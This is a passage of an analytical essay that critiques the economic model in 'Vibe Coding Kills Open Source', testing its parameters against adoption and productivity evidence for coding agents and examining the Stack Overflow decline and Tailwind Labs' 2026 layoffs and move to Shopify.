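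Kovach and Tserenjigmid's *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) notes that applied researchers commonly, but not always, impose this ordering. It cites a 1987 study whose estimates implied that people substituted more readily between groups than within them. The ordering is a claim about how people behave, so data could contradict it.

The main argument for it in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" is that both modes deliver the same functions. This is convincing for a professional programmer, who could do the job either way, but less so for somebody who can't program, for whom reading the documentation is no substitute for asking an agent. Some packages are also close to duplicates of one another. A programmer who needs to format dates may care a good deal about whether an agent does the work and very little about which date library it uses.

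The paper's other argument is that people adopted AI coding quickly, which suggests that they switch easily. But a high adoption share can also result from agents that are much more productive than direct use, even if θ is low. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" makes this point later and calls it crucial to distinguish the two cases. The next table shows why. In every row, 70 percent of users go through agents, variety falls by 70 percent, and γ, σ and β keep the values used above.

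| θ | Agent productivity needed (ζ) | Gain from the option of an agent | Projects built | Average quality | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.03 | +173% | −68% | +3% | +25% |
| 1.5 | 1.76 | +123% | −70% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.33 | +49% | −74% | −5% | −36% |
| 10 | 1.09 | +13% | −77% | −8% | −54% |

The adoption share alone doesn't distinguish these rows. Users do worst in the last row, where agents are hardly better than direct use but people switch to them anyway because switching is so easy. The prediction that developers will release fewer packages is therefore much more robust than the prediction that users will be worse off.

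### Costs that agents may also reduce

In the model, agents only make existing packages easier to use. They don't reduce the cost of a developer's own labour, κ, or the cost of sharing a project, τ. But people largely use coding agents to write new code, so κ should fall too.

A rough calculation suggests that cheaper programming changes the long-run result very little. Demirer and colleagues measured a 50 percent increase in projects, while the short-run theorem produces an increase of only 16 percent. For the model to reach 50 percent, labour costs would also have to fall by about 29 percent. If they stayed that low in the long run, developers would build 67 percent fewer projects instead of 74 percent fewer, and users would be 31 percent worse off instead of 36 percent. The number of released packages would still fall by 70 percent, because κ doesn't affect it.

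A lower sharing cost would change the outcome a lot. This cost, τ, covers packaging, documentation and ongoing maintenance, and agents can help with all of these. If τ fell by 70 percent along with the reward, developers would release as many packages as before AI, and at these parameter values users would be exactly as well off as before. The unpopular new apps on the marketplaces suggest that publishing has become easier, at least for apps. Maintenance may not have, since maintainers now also have to deal with low-quality submissions from other people's agents. The paper holds τ constant throughout, and its long-run result depends more on that choice than on its assumptions about the cost of writing code.

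### What a complete collapse would require

A loss of 70 percent is severe, but it would leave a working open-source ecosystem. The number of packages approaches zero only as v approaches 1. At 90 percent adoption, developers release 90 percent fewer packages and users are 58 percent worse off than before AI. At 99 percent adoption, users are 82 percent worse off. No finite ζ makes v equal 1, and if θ = 3, agents would have to be about 4.6 times as productive as direct use for adoption to reach 99 percent.

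Complete collapse also requires that users who go through agents bring developers no reward. Suppose each of them brought a tenth of what a direct user does. At 70 percent adoption, this would help only moderately, leaving users 25 percent worse off than before AI. But at 99 percent adoption, users would be about 7 percent better off, even though developers would release 89 percent fewer packages. This is because the reward could not fall below a tenth of its old level, while the benefit from better agents would keep growing.

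In the model, at 70 percent adoption, users would be 57 percent better off than before AI if maintainers kept their full reward, but 36 percent worse off if maintainers lost the reward that users who now work through agents used to bring. The short-run theorem gives a gain of only 5 percent because it excludes use through agents. Keeping the number of projects at its old level would take slightly less than the full reward.

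### Limitations that the authors acknowledge

In the model, each project has one developer, who bears the whole cost and receives the whole reward. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" says that larger teams soften the negative effects only marginally.

The model also leaves out network effects, except that existing software lowers the cost of building more. A package usually becomes more useful as more people use it, because users find bugs and write guides. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" suggests that including such effects could speed up a decline.

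"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" treats direct and mediated use as substitutes, arguing that how a package gets into a program is unlikely to affect how well it works there. The paper concedes that an agent may overlook parts of a large package, because the agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

The model also has no separate sector for enterprise software, where a company sells the same product to many clients for a licence fee or subscription. Such a company can charge for access however the customer uses the product, so agents threaten its income much less. The model's typical user instead assembles a one-off program. The omission is substantial because large enterprises accounted for more than 69 percent of the market for open-source services in 2022, according to an estimate the authors cite.

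The boundary between the two sectors may also be shifting. Malo and colleagues report a survey of organisations in which 32 percent of respondents said they had decided against at least one software purchase because they could build the functions with coding agents. They caution that such answers don't measure how much spending this displaced. Organisations that build from open-source packages instead of buying software would be new users of open source, whereas the model keeps the number of users fixed. Under the traditional business model, however, these new users would add nothing to maintainers' reward, because they would use the packages through agents.

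Packages in the model differ only in quality. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" notes that real packages also differ in visibility. Some are applications that people choose by name, while others are infrastructure that many programs depend on and few people notice. According to the paper, some packages could gain from vibe coding even if users as a whole lose.

cURL, a tool that programs use to request data over the internet, is an extreme case of infrastructure. Learner reports its maintainers' estimate that its main component has been installed more than 20 billion times, and writes that only a tiny fraction of the people who use it know it exists. Nearly all of that use was indirect long before AI agents, because it came through other software. The theorem's 70 percent loss of reward can hardly apply to a project like this, which never had the direct attention of most of its users. It fits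 much better a package whose users used to come to its website to learn how it works.

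## How much reward maintainers must keep, and how firm the numbers are

AI agents make new projects easier to build, so developers could get a little less reward from each user and still start as many projects as they did before AI. Koren and colleagues calculate how much less in Theorem 4, which applies whether the reward is money, reputation or anything else.

### The reward that keeps people starting projects

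The derivation begins with the free-entry condition from the long-run model, in which the reward per user, π, and the usefulness of packages, u, can both change:

m^η ∝ u^β · π^(η + β/σ)

For the number of projects, m, to stay the same, the gain from a higher u has to cancel the loss from a lower π. If π₀ is the reward per user before AI, this means

u^β · (π/π₀)^(η + β/σ) = 1

Replacing u with (1 − v)^(−1/θ) and solving for the reward gives the minimum:

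π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

At the parameter values used so far, ω (omega) is 0.1. If 70 percent of users go through agents, the reward must be at least 0.3^0.1, or 89 percent, of its old level. The reward can therefore fall by at most 11 percent, but under the traditional business model it falls by 70 percent.

The reward to maintainers can fall by the same percentage as the cost of a new project. That cost falls little because existing software is a third of what goes into new software. At 70 percent adoption, agents make packages 49 percent more useful, but this lowers the cost by only about 12 percent. A lower reward also leaves developers with fewer packages to build on, which reduces the saving to 11 percent.

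### Two ways to make up the loss

Koren and colleagues next divide the reward into two parts. A share α (alpha) of the old reward doesn't depend on how people use the package, as with a foundation grant or an enterprise licence. The rest depends on use. A direct user brings all of the usage-dependent amount, and a user who goes through an agent brings a fraction 1 − ρ of it. The authors call ρ (rho) the vibe discount. Averaging over all users gives

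π/π₀ = 1 − (1 − α)ρv

Setting α to 0 and ρ to 1 brings back the traditional business model, in which the reward falls to 1 − v.

At 70 percent adoption, the reward stays above the minimum only if (1 − α)ρ is at most 0.16. If all income depends on use, a mediated user must bring at least 84 percent of what a direct user brings. If mediated users bring nothing, at least 84 percent of the old reward must come from sources that don't depend on use. The two percentages are equal because α and ρ enter the formula only through the product (1 − α)ρ. If half of the old reward is independent of use, mediated users must bring at least 68 percent of what direct users bring.

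The 84 percent for independent income is a share of maintainers' reward before AI. Their total reward would be smaller after AI, so independent sources would make up about 95 percent of it.

The authors write that enterprise and foundation funding falls well short of this level in many open-source ecosystems. A footnote cites the manuscript's empirical section as evidence, but that section doesn't break down maintainers' income. The closest figure it gives is that 69 percent of the open-source services market comes from large enterprises, though that market includes the revenue of service companies, which may pass little of it on to maintainers. The manuscript therefore doesn't show how far α is from 0.84.

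### What the 84 percent protects

Theorem 4 holds the number of projects that developers start at its old level, including those they never release. At the minimum reward, developers release 11 percent fewer packages than before AI, but users end up 44 percent better off. The packages are 4 percent better on average, and agents make them much easier to use.

The reward needed to keep users exactly as well off as before is much lower. Koren and colleagues don't calculate it, but it follows from their equations. In equilibrium, users' benefit is proportional to u · π^(1/σ − 1/γ) · m^(1/γ). Substituting for m from the free-entry condition and collecting terms gives

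U/U₀ = [u · (π/π₀)^(1/σ)]^(1 + β/(γη))

Users are no worse off as long as the expression in brackets is at least 1. Since u is (1 − v)^(−1/θ), this means

π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^(σ/θ)

With σ = 1.5, θ = 3 and 70 percent adoption, the reward must be at least 0.3^0.5, or 55 percent, of its old level. If all income depends on use, each mediated user needs to bring in only about 35 percent as much as a direct user.

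The table compares the possible targets at 70 percent adoption. The last row is the traditional business model.

| Kept at its level before AI | Reward needed (before AI = 100) | Contribution of a mediated user | Projects built | Packages released | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages released | 100 | 100% | +16% | 0 | +57% |
| Projects built | 89 | 84% | 0 | −11% | +44% |
| Benefit to users | 55 | 35% | −45% | −45% | 0 |
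| None of these | 30 | 0% | −74% | −70% | −36% |

The 84 percent figure is the right one if the goal is for as many people to start open-source projects as do now. Avoiding harm to users would take far less. There is still reason to aim higher than 35 percent, because the model leaves out most of the ways packages become more useful as more people work on them, and so may understate what users lose when 45 percent of projects disappear.

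The same calculation explains the claim in the paper's conclusion that average quality declines with adoption if ρ exceeds σ/θ, which is 0.5 at these values. None of the paper's theorems contains this threshold, but in the model average quality rises and falls with users' benefit as agents spread, because more valuable software makes new projects cheaper and so increases the competition for release. When few people use agents, (1 − v)^(σ/θ) is approximately 1 − (σ/θ)v. If all income depends on use, the reward is 1 − ρv, so quality and welfare fall when the first people switch if ρ is above σ/θ.

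The condition is less strict at higher adoption because the gain from agents grows faster than the loss of reward. If mediated users contributed 35 percent, users' benefit would fall to about 3 percent below its old level at around 45 percent adoption, then recover by the time adoption reached 70 percent. If they contributed half, users would lose nothing at any level of adoption.

### Where β, σ and γ come from

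All these percentages depend on parameter values that the authors had to borrow from other settings.

The authors base β, the share of existing software in making new software, on studies of inputs and output at information technology firms. In these studies, 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.6 to 0.7 percent, and 1 percent more software or other intangible assets raises it by 0.03 to 0.36 percent. The authors choose one third for β because they put the effect of intangibles at roughly half that of labour. One third is near the top of the range, but the studies measure something broader than programmers' use of open-source packages, and programmers may depend on packages more than the average firm depends on its software. They give two thirds as a plausible upper bound because about that share of developers' effort goes into implementing and optimising code.

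Nobody has estimated σ, the substitutability of packages, for open source. The value of 1.5 comes from Clements and Ohashi's 2005 study of how the variety of video games affected US demand for consoles between 1994 and 2002. Koren and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because they expect packages to be harder to substitute than games. If σ were 1.2 and γ/σ stayed at 2, users in the traditional model would be 50 percent worse off instead of 36 percent, and mediated users would have to contribute 45 percent to prevent a loss. But some packages are near duplicates, so σ could also exceed 1.5. If σ were 2, users would be 20 percent worse off, and a contribution of 21 percent would be enough.

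The authors base γ on a slope of about 2 in the log-log plot of GitHub stars, but their estimates range from 1.08 for all repositories with stars to 2.24 for the most popular ones. The line therefore bends, which weakens the case for a Pareto distribution across the whole range.

The manuscript describes the samples with slopes of 2.24 and 2.07 as the top 10 and 5 percent of repositories. But the regressions use medians for bands of ranks, and these samples are the top 10 and 5 percent of the bands (59 and 30 of 581). The bands are logarithmic, so those at the top hold very few repositories. If the bands are evenly spaced on the log scale, the top 59 cover only about the 60 most-starred repositories on GitHub. The γ for ordinary packages should probably be lower than 3.

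γ has little effect on these results. With a slope of 1.08, users are 40 percent worse off under the traditional model instead of 36 percent, and the 84 percent figure falls to 82 percent.

Koren and colleagues name θ = 4 and β = 2/3 as alternatives to their main values but don't report results for them. The next table gives those results, calculated from their formulas at 70 percent adoption. The number of packages released falls by 70 percent in every row. The two columns on the right show how much a mediated user would have to contribute, as a percentage of what a direct user contributes.

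| θ | β | Projects built | Average quality | Benefit to users | Contribution to keep projects | Contribution to keep users' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | −74% | −5% | −36% | 84% | 35% |
| 4 | 1/3 | −75% | −6% | −43% | 88% | 48% |
| 3 | 2/3 | −79% | −11% | −40% | 72% | 35% |
| 4 | 2/3 | −80% | −13% | −48% | 78% | 48% |

A higher β makes the collapse under the traditional model worse, because each lost package does more damage to future projects. It also makes the number of projects easier to sustain, because better tools then lower costs by more. It doesn't change the contribution needed to protect users, which depends only on σ, θ and the adoption share.

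### Why fast adoption does not reveal θ

θ matters most for whether users lose. As the long-run results showed, the same adoption share can come from people who switch easily (a high θ) or from very productive agents (a high ζ), and users do much better in the second case.

The speed of adoption can't distinguish between them either. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Its training data were functions that people wrote in 2018, before capable models existed, and AI-written versions of them. According to ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US*, the researchers found that the share of AI-written code in the United States rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 29 percent at the end of 2024.

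If these were values of v, ζ would have had to double over the period with θ = 3, rise by only 23 percent with θ = 10, and nearly quadruple with θ = 1.5. Koren and colleagues report a large improvement on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can resolve real issues from GitHub projects. The best model solved 1.96 percent of them in 2024, and a later model from the same family solved 74.2 percent by early 2026. Improvements this large could produce rapid adoption even if people were reluctant to switch.

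### What the productivity experiments imply

Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring both adoption and productivity. Rearranging the formula for u gives

θ = ln(1/(1 − v)) / ln u

Koren and colleagues infer a θ of about 2.8 from adoption shares and from experiments in which AI assistance raised productivity by 26 to 56 percent. They don't say which share they paired with which productivity gain, and the estimate depends heavily on that pairing.

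The lower figure comes from field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which developers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks per week. The higher figure comes from an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which 95 programmers built a web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, finished about 55 percent faster. If that means they took about 55 percent less time, their output per hour more than doubled, and treating the result as a 56 percent gain overstates θ.

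The study of Python code gives a better pair of figures, because it measures AI use and output for the same developers. In the version published in *Science*, Daniotti and co-authors (2026) estimate that going from no AI use to 29 percent raised the number of commits by 3.6 percent. Senior developers accounted for the entire gain. Errors in the classifier probably make the estimate too low, so they also scale the results of several experiments to 29 percent use, which gives a productivity gain of 6.0 to 15.7 percent.

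The next table shows what these and other pairings imply. The last column gives users' benefit under the traditional model at 70 percent adoption, with the other parameters at their main values. The gains in the last two rows are those that Demirer and colleagues found for the full range of AI tools.

| Adoption share | Productivity gain | Implied θ | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 3.6% (commits, Daniotti) | 9.7 | −53% |
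| 29% | 6.0–15.7% (scaled experiments, Daniotti) | 5.9–2.3 | −49% to −28% |
| 29% | 26% (field experiments, not scaled) | 1.5 | about 0 |
| 70% | 26–56% (experiments, not scaled) | 5.2–2.7 | −47% to −33% |
| 70% | 30% (releases, Demirer and colleagues) | 4.6 | −46% |
| 70% | 180% (commits, Demirer and colleagues) | 1.2 | +29% |

Most of the pairings put θ well above 1.5, as the paper's pessimistic result requires. The two exceptions are the least convincing, because the third row combines a gain among people who were given an assistant with an adoption share from a different population, and the last row counts commits, which have grown much faster than finished software. On this evidence, users would probably lose under the traditional business model, but the loss could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

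These studies all measure how fast people write code. In the model, θ concerns whether someone who needs a package deals with it directly or leaves that to an agent, and nobody has measured this choice. A programmer who accepts Copilot's suggestions may still read every package's documentation.

The early experiments also predate the agents that the paper is about. Demirer and colleagues find that autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent, and that agents working alongside the developer raised them by a further 109 percent. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study, saw no such increase. This suggests that ζ has risen considerably and helped drive adoption.

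Other measurements are less favourable to agents. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to a survey by the software company Atlassian described in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). These are developers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers were 19 percent slower when they could use early-2025 AI tools, and they overestimated how much the tools helped. The model can't represent this result, because its users always choose the mode that works better for them.

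*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conflicting studies and suggests that AI brings real gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or reverse on large, mature codebases. It notes that no study has tested this directly. If this is right, someone assembling a one-off program would gain a lot from an agent and the maintainer of an old package would gain little, but the model gives users and developers the same u. The cost of maintaining open source would then fall by less than the model assumes, and maintainers would need to keep more of their reward than Theorem 4 implies.

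### How far adoption has gone in 2026

The paper's examples use 70 percent adoption as an illustration, not an estimate. The manuscript describes vibe coding as going from almost nothing to "majority usage within two years", but its broadest measurement is the 29 percent figure for Python functions. It also cites figures for single companies. More than a quarter of new code at Google was AI-generated in October 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put his company's share at 70 to 90 percent in September 2025.

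Newer figures are much higher. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code reached 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, though engineers still approve the code. The same article cites a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

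A larger survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, covers a wider group of companies and countries. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers about their use of agents (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reports that 90 percent of respondents used coding agents every week and that AI generated 47 percent of their code.

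Traces in public repositories suggest lower adoption. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of coding agents, such as instruction files written for an agent or commits that name one as co-author. They estimate that 22 to 29 percent of the projects had adopted agents by 21 February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gave an estimate of 15 to 19 percent for mid-October 2025.

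Such counts miss a lot because developers can turn off many of the traces and some agents leave hardly any. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 28,154 commits by Claude Code when they searched for its account name, and 850,157 when they also searched for its signature in commit messages. They consider even the larger number a minimum.

If v were 47 percent, the traditional model would leave users 21 percent worse off. Mediated users would have to contribute 87 percent as much as direct users to keep the number of projects from falling, and 42 percent as much to keep users from being worse off. If v were 90 percent, these figures would be 77 and 24 percent. The required contributions fall as adoption rises because agents then bring larger gains.

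However, neither figure from the JetBrains survey is a value of v. A developer whose agent writes half the code might still visit every project's website, or might no longer visit any.

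## Documentation visits, public questions and the Tailwind case

Koren and colleagues look at Tailwind CSS and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to see whether developers still read packages' documentation and ask questions about the packages. They argue that people use open-source software more than ever but have less direct contact with it.

One graph in the paper compares weekly npm downloads of Tailwind CSS with the number of Stack Overflow questions tagged with its name, setting both to 100 for March 2025. Downloads rise steadily while questions decline. A second graph shows questions declining across Stack Overflow as a whole. The paper also cites a study of ChatGPT's effect on the site and a few figures from Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, on visits and revenue.

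The first graph is weaker evidence than it looks. If programmers are leaving Stack Overflow altogether, questions about Tailwind will fall there whatever people think of Tailwind, so the two graphs may largely reflect the same event. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use Tailwind, because AI agents and the automated systems that build and test websites fetch the same packages repeatedly.

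### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had already been falling for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so comparing the site before and after that date would mix the effect of ChatGPT with the older decline. In a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues instead compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms whose users had little access to ChatGPT. This method excludes anything that reduced activity equally on all the platforms. According to Koren and colleagues' summary, access to ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25 percent within six months.

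The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, activity on Stack Overflow would have moved in parallel with activity on the other platforms. Nobody can check this directly, but it is a much weaker assumption than that nothing else changed. The result concerns the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which answered questions but didn't install packages or build whole programs.

The decline has since grown well beyond 25 percent. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database. The last column is calculated from these counts.

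| Month | New questions | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | −47% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −84% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −77% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −77% |

By 24 October 2026 the database held 808 questions for that month. At that rate, October would end at around 1,000 again. Cornelißen notes that the true fall is probably a little steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had more time to delete older ones.

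### Other reasons for the decline

Questions fell by almost half between the peak and the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause. But that earlier decline averaged only about 7 percent a year. If it had continued at that rate, people would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, puts part of the blame for Stack Overflow's decline on its community. From 2014 Stack Overflow moderated questions strictly, and nearly half of the questions from new users were closed or marked down. This fits the timing of the early slide well, but it doesn't explain why the decline sped up so much after 2022, eight years later. Strict moderation and the arrival of chatbots probably reinforced each other, because people who had put up with an unfriendly site for lack of an alternative could now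 ask a chatbot, which won't reject a question for being too basic.

Questions may also have declined because most common ones already have answers. Stack Overflow has more than 24 million questions, and a beginner with a familiar error message can usually find an old thread about it. This too would cause a slow decline, partly offset by questions about new languages and packages, so it can hardly account for a loss of 77 percent in nine months. If people are finding old answers, fewer questions needn't mean fewer readers. But Koren and colleagues write that overall traffic to the site has also fallen sharply, which suggests that readers have left as well.

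The spread of AI tools fits the timing after 2022 better, though not perfectly. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a review of the company's own surveys, reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The share grew by only about a quarter between the last two surveys, yet the monthly number of questions fell by more than three quarters during 2025. If AI caused most of that fall, the main reason must be that people who already used AI relied on it for more of their questions. Huxiu plausibly suggests that assistants inside the code editor often solve a problem before the programmer thinks to ask anyone.

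The people who answer questions have been leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports a study in which Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Those with a high reputation on the site withdrew at an accelerating rate. Huxiu says experts are leaving because AI-generated content makes it harder for them to get recognition for their own work. If so, this resembles the mechanism in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source", where people contribute less once they get less attention for it. But experts also have less reason to visit a site that gets few questions.

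Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community wrote in October 2026 that obituaries for the site "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of that knowledge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). Koren and colleagues could accept this without changing their argument, since it describes people who still benefit from the answers without visiting the site where others wrote them. Stack Overflow can also offer AI developers licences to its archive, which it advertises as a way to improve their models. The maintainer of a package with a permissive licence cannot easily do the same, because everyone already has the right to use the code.

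This is good evidence that programmers have changed how they get help, and that AI has been the main reason since 2022. It is much weaker evidence about maintainers' rewards, because Stack Overflow's users mostly get their answers from one another, and a maintainer earns nothing directly when somebody posts a question there. The paper relies on Tailwind to connect the loss of attention with a loss of income.

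### How Tailwind made money from its documentation

Tailwind CSS is a free set of ready-made instructions that programmers use to control the colours, spacing and layout of a web page. It has become close to a standard. In a 2025 survey cited by BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (2026), 51 percent of respondents used it.

Wathan's company, Tailwind Labs, funded the free framework mostly by selling finished designs built with it. Its main product, Tailwind Plus, contains templates for whole websites, a kit for building user interfaces, and page components such as menus and forms. Customers paid once and kept access for life, as Wathan explained in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus*. The price was roughly $300 to $400.

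The company found its customers through the documentation. A programmer who forgot the name of a styling instruction would look it up on Tailwind's website, notice the paid designs there, and perhaps buy them to save a few days of work. Wathan called the documentation "the only way people find out about our commercial products" in a GitHub comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). On Practical AI, Koren likewise traced the fall in revenue to this dependence on website visits.

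The company sold lifetime access, so someone who bought the designs in 2021 had no reason to pay again. Each month's revenue had to come largely from people who had just discovered them.

### The layoffs of January 2026

Tailwind's revenue peaked in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and then declined steadily. In March 2026, Wathan told Rob Walling, host of the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us, that it had been dropping by about $15,000 a month (*What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*). The company had eight people at its largest and could still pay everyone, so each month seemed like the low point. Wathan made a proper forecast only at the end of 2025, and it showed that within about six months the company wouldn't be able to cover its wages.

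Tailwind Labs laid off three of its four engineers on 6 January 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that this left the three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee.

The public learned of this through an argument about documentation. Months earlier, a contributor had proposed adding a plain-text version of Tailwind's documentation that AI models could read easily. Wathan had not acted on the proposal, and when somebody complained about the delay just after the layoffs, he replied that the company couldn't afford to work on it. Tailwind was more popular than ever, but visits to the documentation were down about 40 percent from early 2023, and revenue was down close to 80 percent. Wathan expected the plain-text version to reduce visits further.

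This refusal fits the paper's mechanism more closely than the revenue figures do. In the model, developers who lose their reward build and release fewer packages. Wathan, who was losing revenue, held back an improvement to an existing package for the same reason. He thought the feature would be good for users, and the work was largely done, but it would have made Tailwind easier to use without visiting the website.

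### Did AI hide the product or replace it?

In Pragmatic AI's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan described two problems that "stack on top of each other". People who ask an AI model about Tailwind don't open the documentation, so fewer of them hear about the paid designs. People who do know about the designs may no longer want them, because an AI tool can generate a menu or a form.

The paper models only the first problem, in which the developer loses only the reward from users who go through an agent. If AI generates what the company sells, direct users become less valuable too. A programmer may read the documentation every day, see the offer for Tailwind Plus each time, and ask Claude for a template instead of buying it.

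Wathan's figures suggest that lost visits explain only part of the fall in revenue. Visits fell 40 percent while revenue fell about 80 percent, so revenue per visit must have fallen by about two thirds. If each visit continued to earn what it earned in January 2026, recovering all the lost visits would raise revenue only from about 20 to 33 percent of its peak.

This calculation treats all visits as equally valuable, but the lost visitors may have been the most likely to buy. They could have been beginners who had never seen the paid designs, for example. For lost visits to explain the whole fall in revenue, the average lost visit would have had to bring in six times as much money as the average remaining visit. Using Walling's estimate that revenue fell by about 70 percent, the ratio would still be 3.5. Differences that large are possible but seem unlikely.

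Part of the decline may have had nothing to do with AI. Wathan told Walling that AI was a big part of the story behind the layoffs, but not "necessarily the whole story". In early 2023 developers were still discovering Tailwind and switching to it. By 2026, in Wathan's view, everyone had heard of it, so there were fewer newcomers to sell to, and more competitors offered similar designs, some of them free. A company that sells lifetime access eventually runs into this problem. Fewer newcomers would also mean fewer visits to the documentation, because people who know a tool well look things up less often.

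Wathan said in January that Tailwind was growing faster than ever. This is compatible with saturation if the growth came mainly from agents and from existing users starting more projects. Koren said on Practical AI that AI agents drove much of the increase in Tailwind's usage. Downloads from these sources bring few new potential customers.

Wathan and Walling disagreed about how much the pricing mattered. Walling thought an annual subscription would have kept revenue much steadier. He recalled that a business of his that relied on one-time sales lost 90 percent of its revenue in a single month of the 2008 financial crisis. Wathan thought team subscriptions might have helped a lot, but expected that individual subscribers would have cancelled anyway once AI could produce the designs for them. If Walling is right, a company with the same product and the same loss of visitors could have avoided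 the layoffs, at least for a while, by selling annual subscriptions.

Visits to Tailwind's documentation had been falling since early 2023, well before agents could build a website on their own. In those first years people were asking chatbots about Tailwind or reading AI-written answers in search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Tailwind CSS Lets Go 75% Of Engineers After 40% Traffic Drop* (2026) blames AI search for the lost traffic and compares Tailwind with the news publishers that have the same complaint. The company loses a visit whether someone asks a chatbot how to centre a button in Tailwind or has an agent install it. But the person asking the chatbot still knows that they are using Tailwind and may recommend it to a colleague, while the person using the agent may never learn its name, so the maintainer loses recognition as well.

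### Sponsors, then Shopify

Wathan's comment spread quickly, along with a podcast episode he recorded. Companies that hadn't answered earlier sponsorship requests now signed up. By March, their payments covered all of Tailwind's expenses, even without any sales of designs.

Wathan was grateful but wary. Companies can easily cut sponsorship when money is short, and some of the sponsors had joined when supporting Tailwind was good publicity. On its *Partners* page, Tailwind CSS offers sponsors direct access to the team and promises to put their brand in front of "tens of millions of frontend developers". That exposure depends partly on visits to the website, so sponsors would get less for their money if developers stopped coming.

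Tailwind Labs also began work on ui.sh, a subscription product meant to help AI tools produce better-looking websites. The company was trying to sell to people who use agents instead of competing with the agents, but it had little time to show that this could work.

On 9 September 2026, Tailwind Labs announced that it was joining the e-commerce company Shopify, which had used its framework for years. BetaKit reports that the companies didn't disclose the price. Wathan wrote in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that programmers and their tools were installing Tailwind more than 110 million times a week. The framework keeps its MIT licence, and the same team will continue to maintain it. Existing customers keep access to Tailwind Plus and ui.sh, but new customers can no longer sign up for either.

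The outcome is better for users than the January news suggested. They still have Tailwind, and its maintainers now have an employer that needs the software to work, whether or not anybody opens the documentation. In the model's terms, the maintainers' reward no longer depends on direct use. The attempt to support the framework by selling things to its users has ended, and according to the paper, vibe coding undermines that arrangement. The rescue also owed a lot to Tailwind's fame. A package with a few thousand users in the same trouble would have had no press coverage, and probably no large company that depended on it.

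### How far one company's experience goes

The Tailwind case shows that a package can become more popular while the income that supports it collapses. Many people would have doubted this before 2026, because more users had usually meant more customers. The case can't show how common this pattern is, because Koren and colleagues chose it for being striking and it has no comparison group. The figures are also round numbers from the founder. Koren has since begun to test whether Tailwind is typical of packages for building websites.

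Few open-source projects publish their documentation traffic or revenue, and some don't collect the data. After Wathan's comment, a member of the forum for Django, a framework for building websites in Python, asked *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* The poster didn't know of any visitor statistics for Django's website but worried that a similar drop there would make the project less attractive to sponsors, who want people to see their names. Django would then lose income even though it sells no templates that AI could replace.

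The other reports are about businesses that sell to developers, and they mostly point to AI replacing what these businesses sell. Walling said AI was also hurting the few companies in TinySeed, a start-up investment programme, that sell ready-made components, because customers now have AI write the code. Wathan said Laracasts, which sells programming lessons, was struggling to interest people in new features of the web framework Laravel because they type less code by hand. Neither account gives figures, and the trouble in both cases isn't that people fail to find the product.

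Better evidence would come from projects that also find their customers through documentation but sell something AI can't generate, such as hosting or technical support. If their revenue has fallen along with visits, the paper's mechanism is operating. If it has held steady despite fewer visits, Tailwind's main problem was that AI could generate what it sold.

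## How AI agents choose packages and what that means for new projects

Tailwind lost visitors but kept its users because AI agents still install it. Programmers used to find new packages through searches, forums and friends. If they now let an agent choose, a new package, which starts with no users, needs the agent to pick it.

### Lower rewards and biased choices

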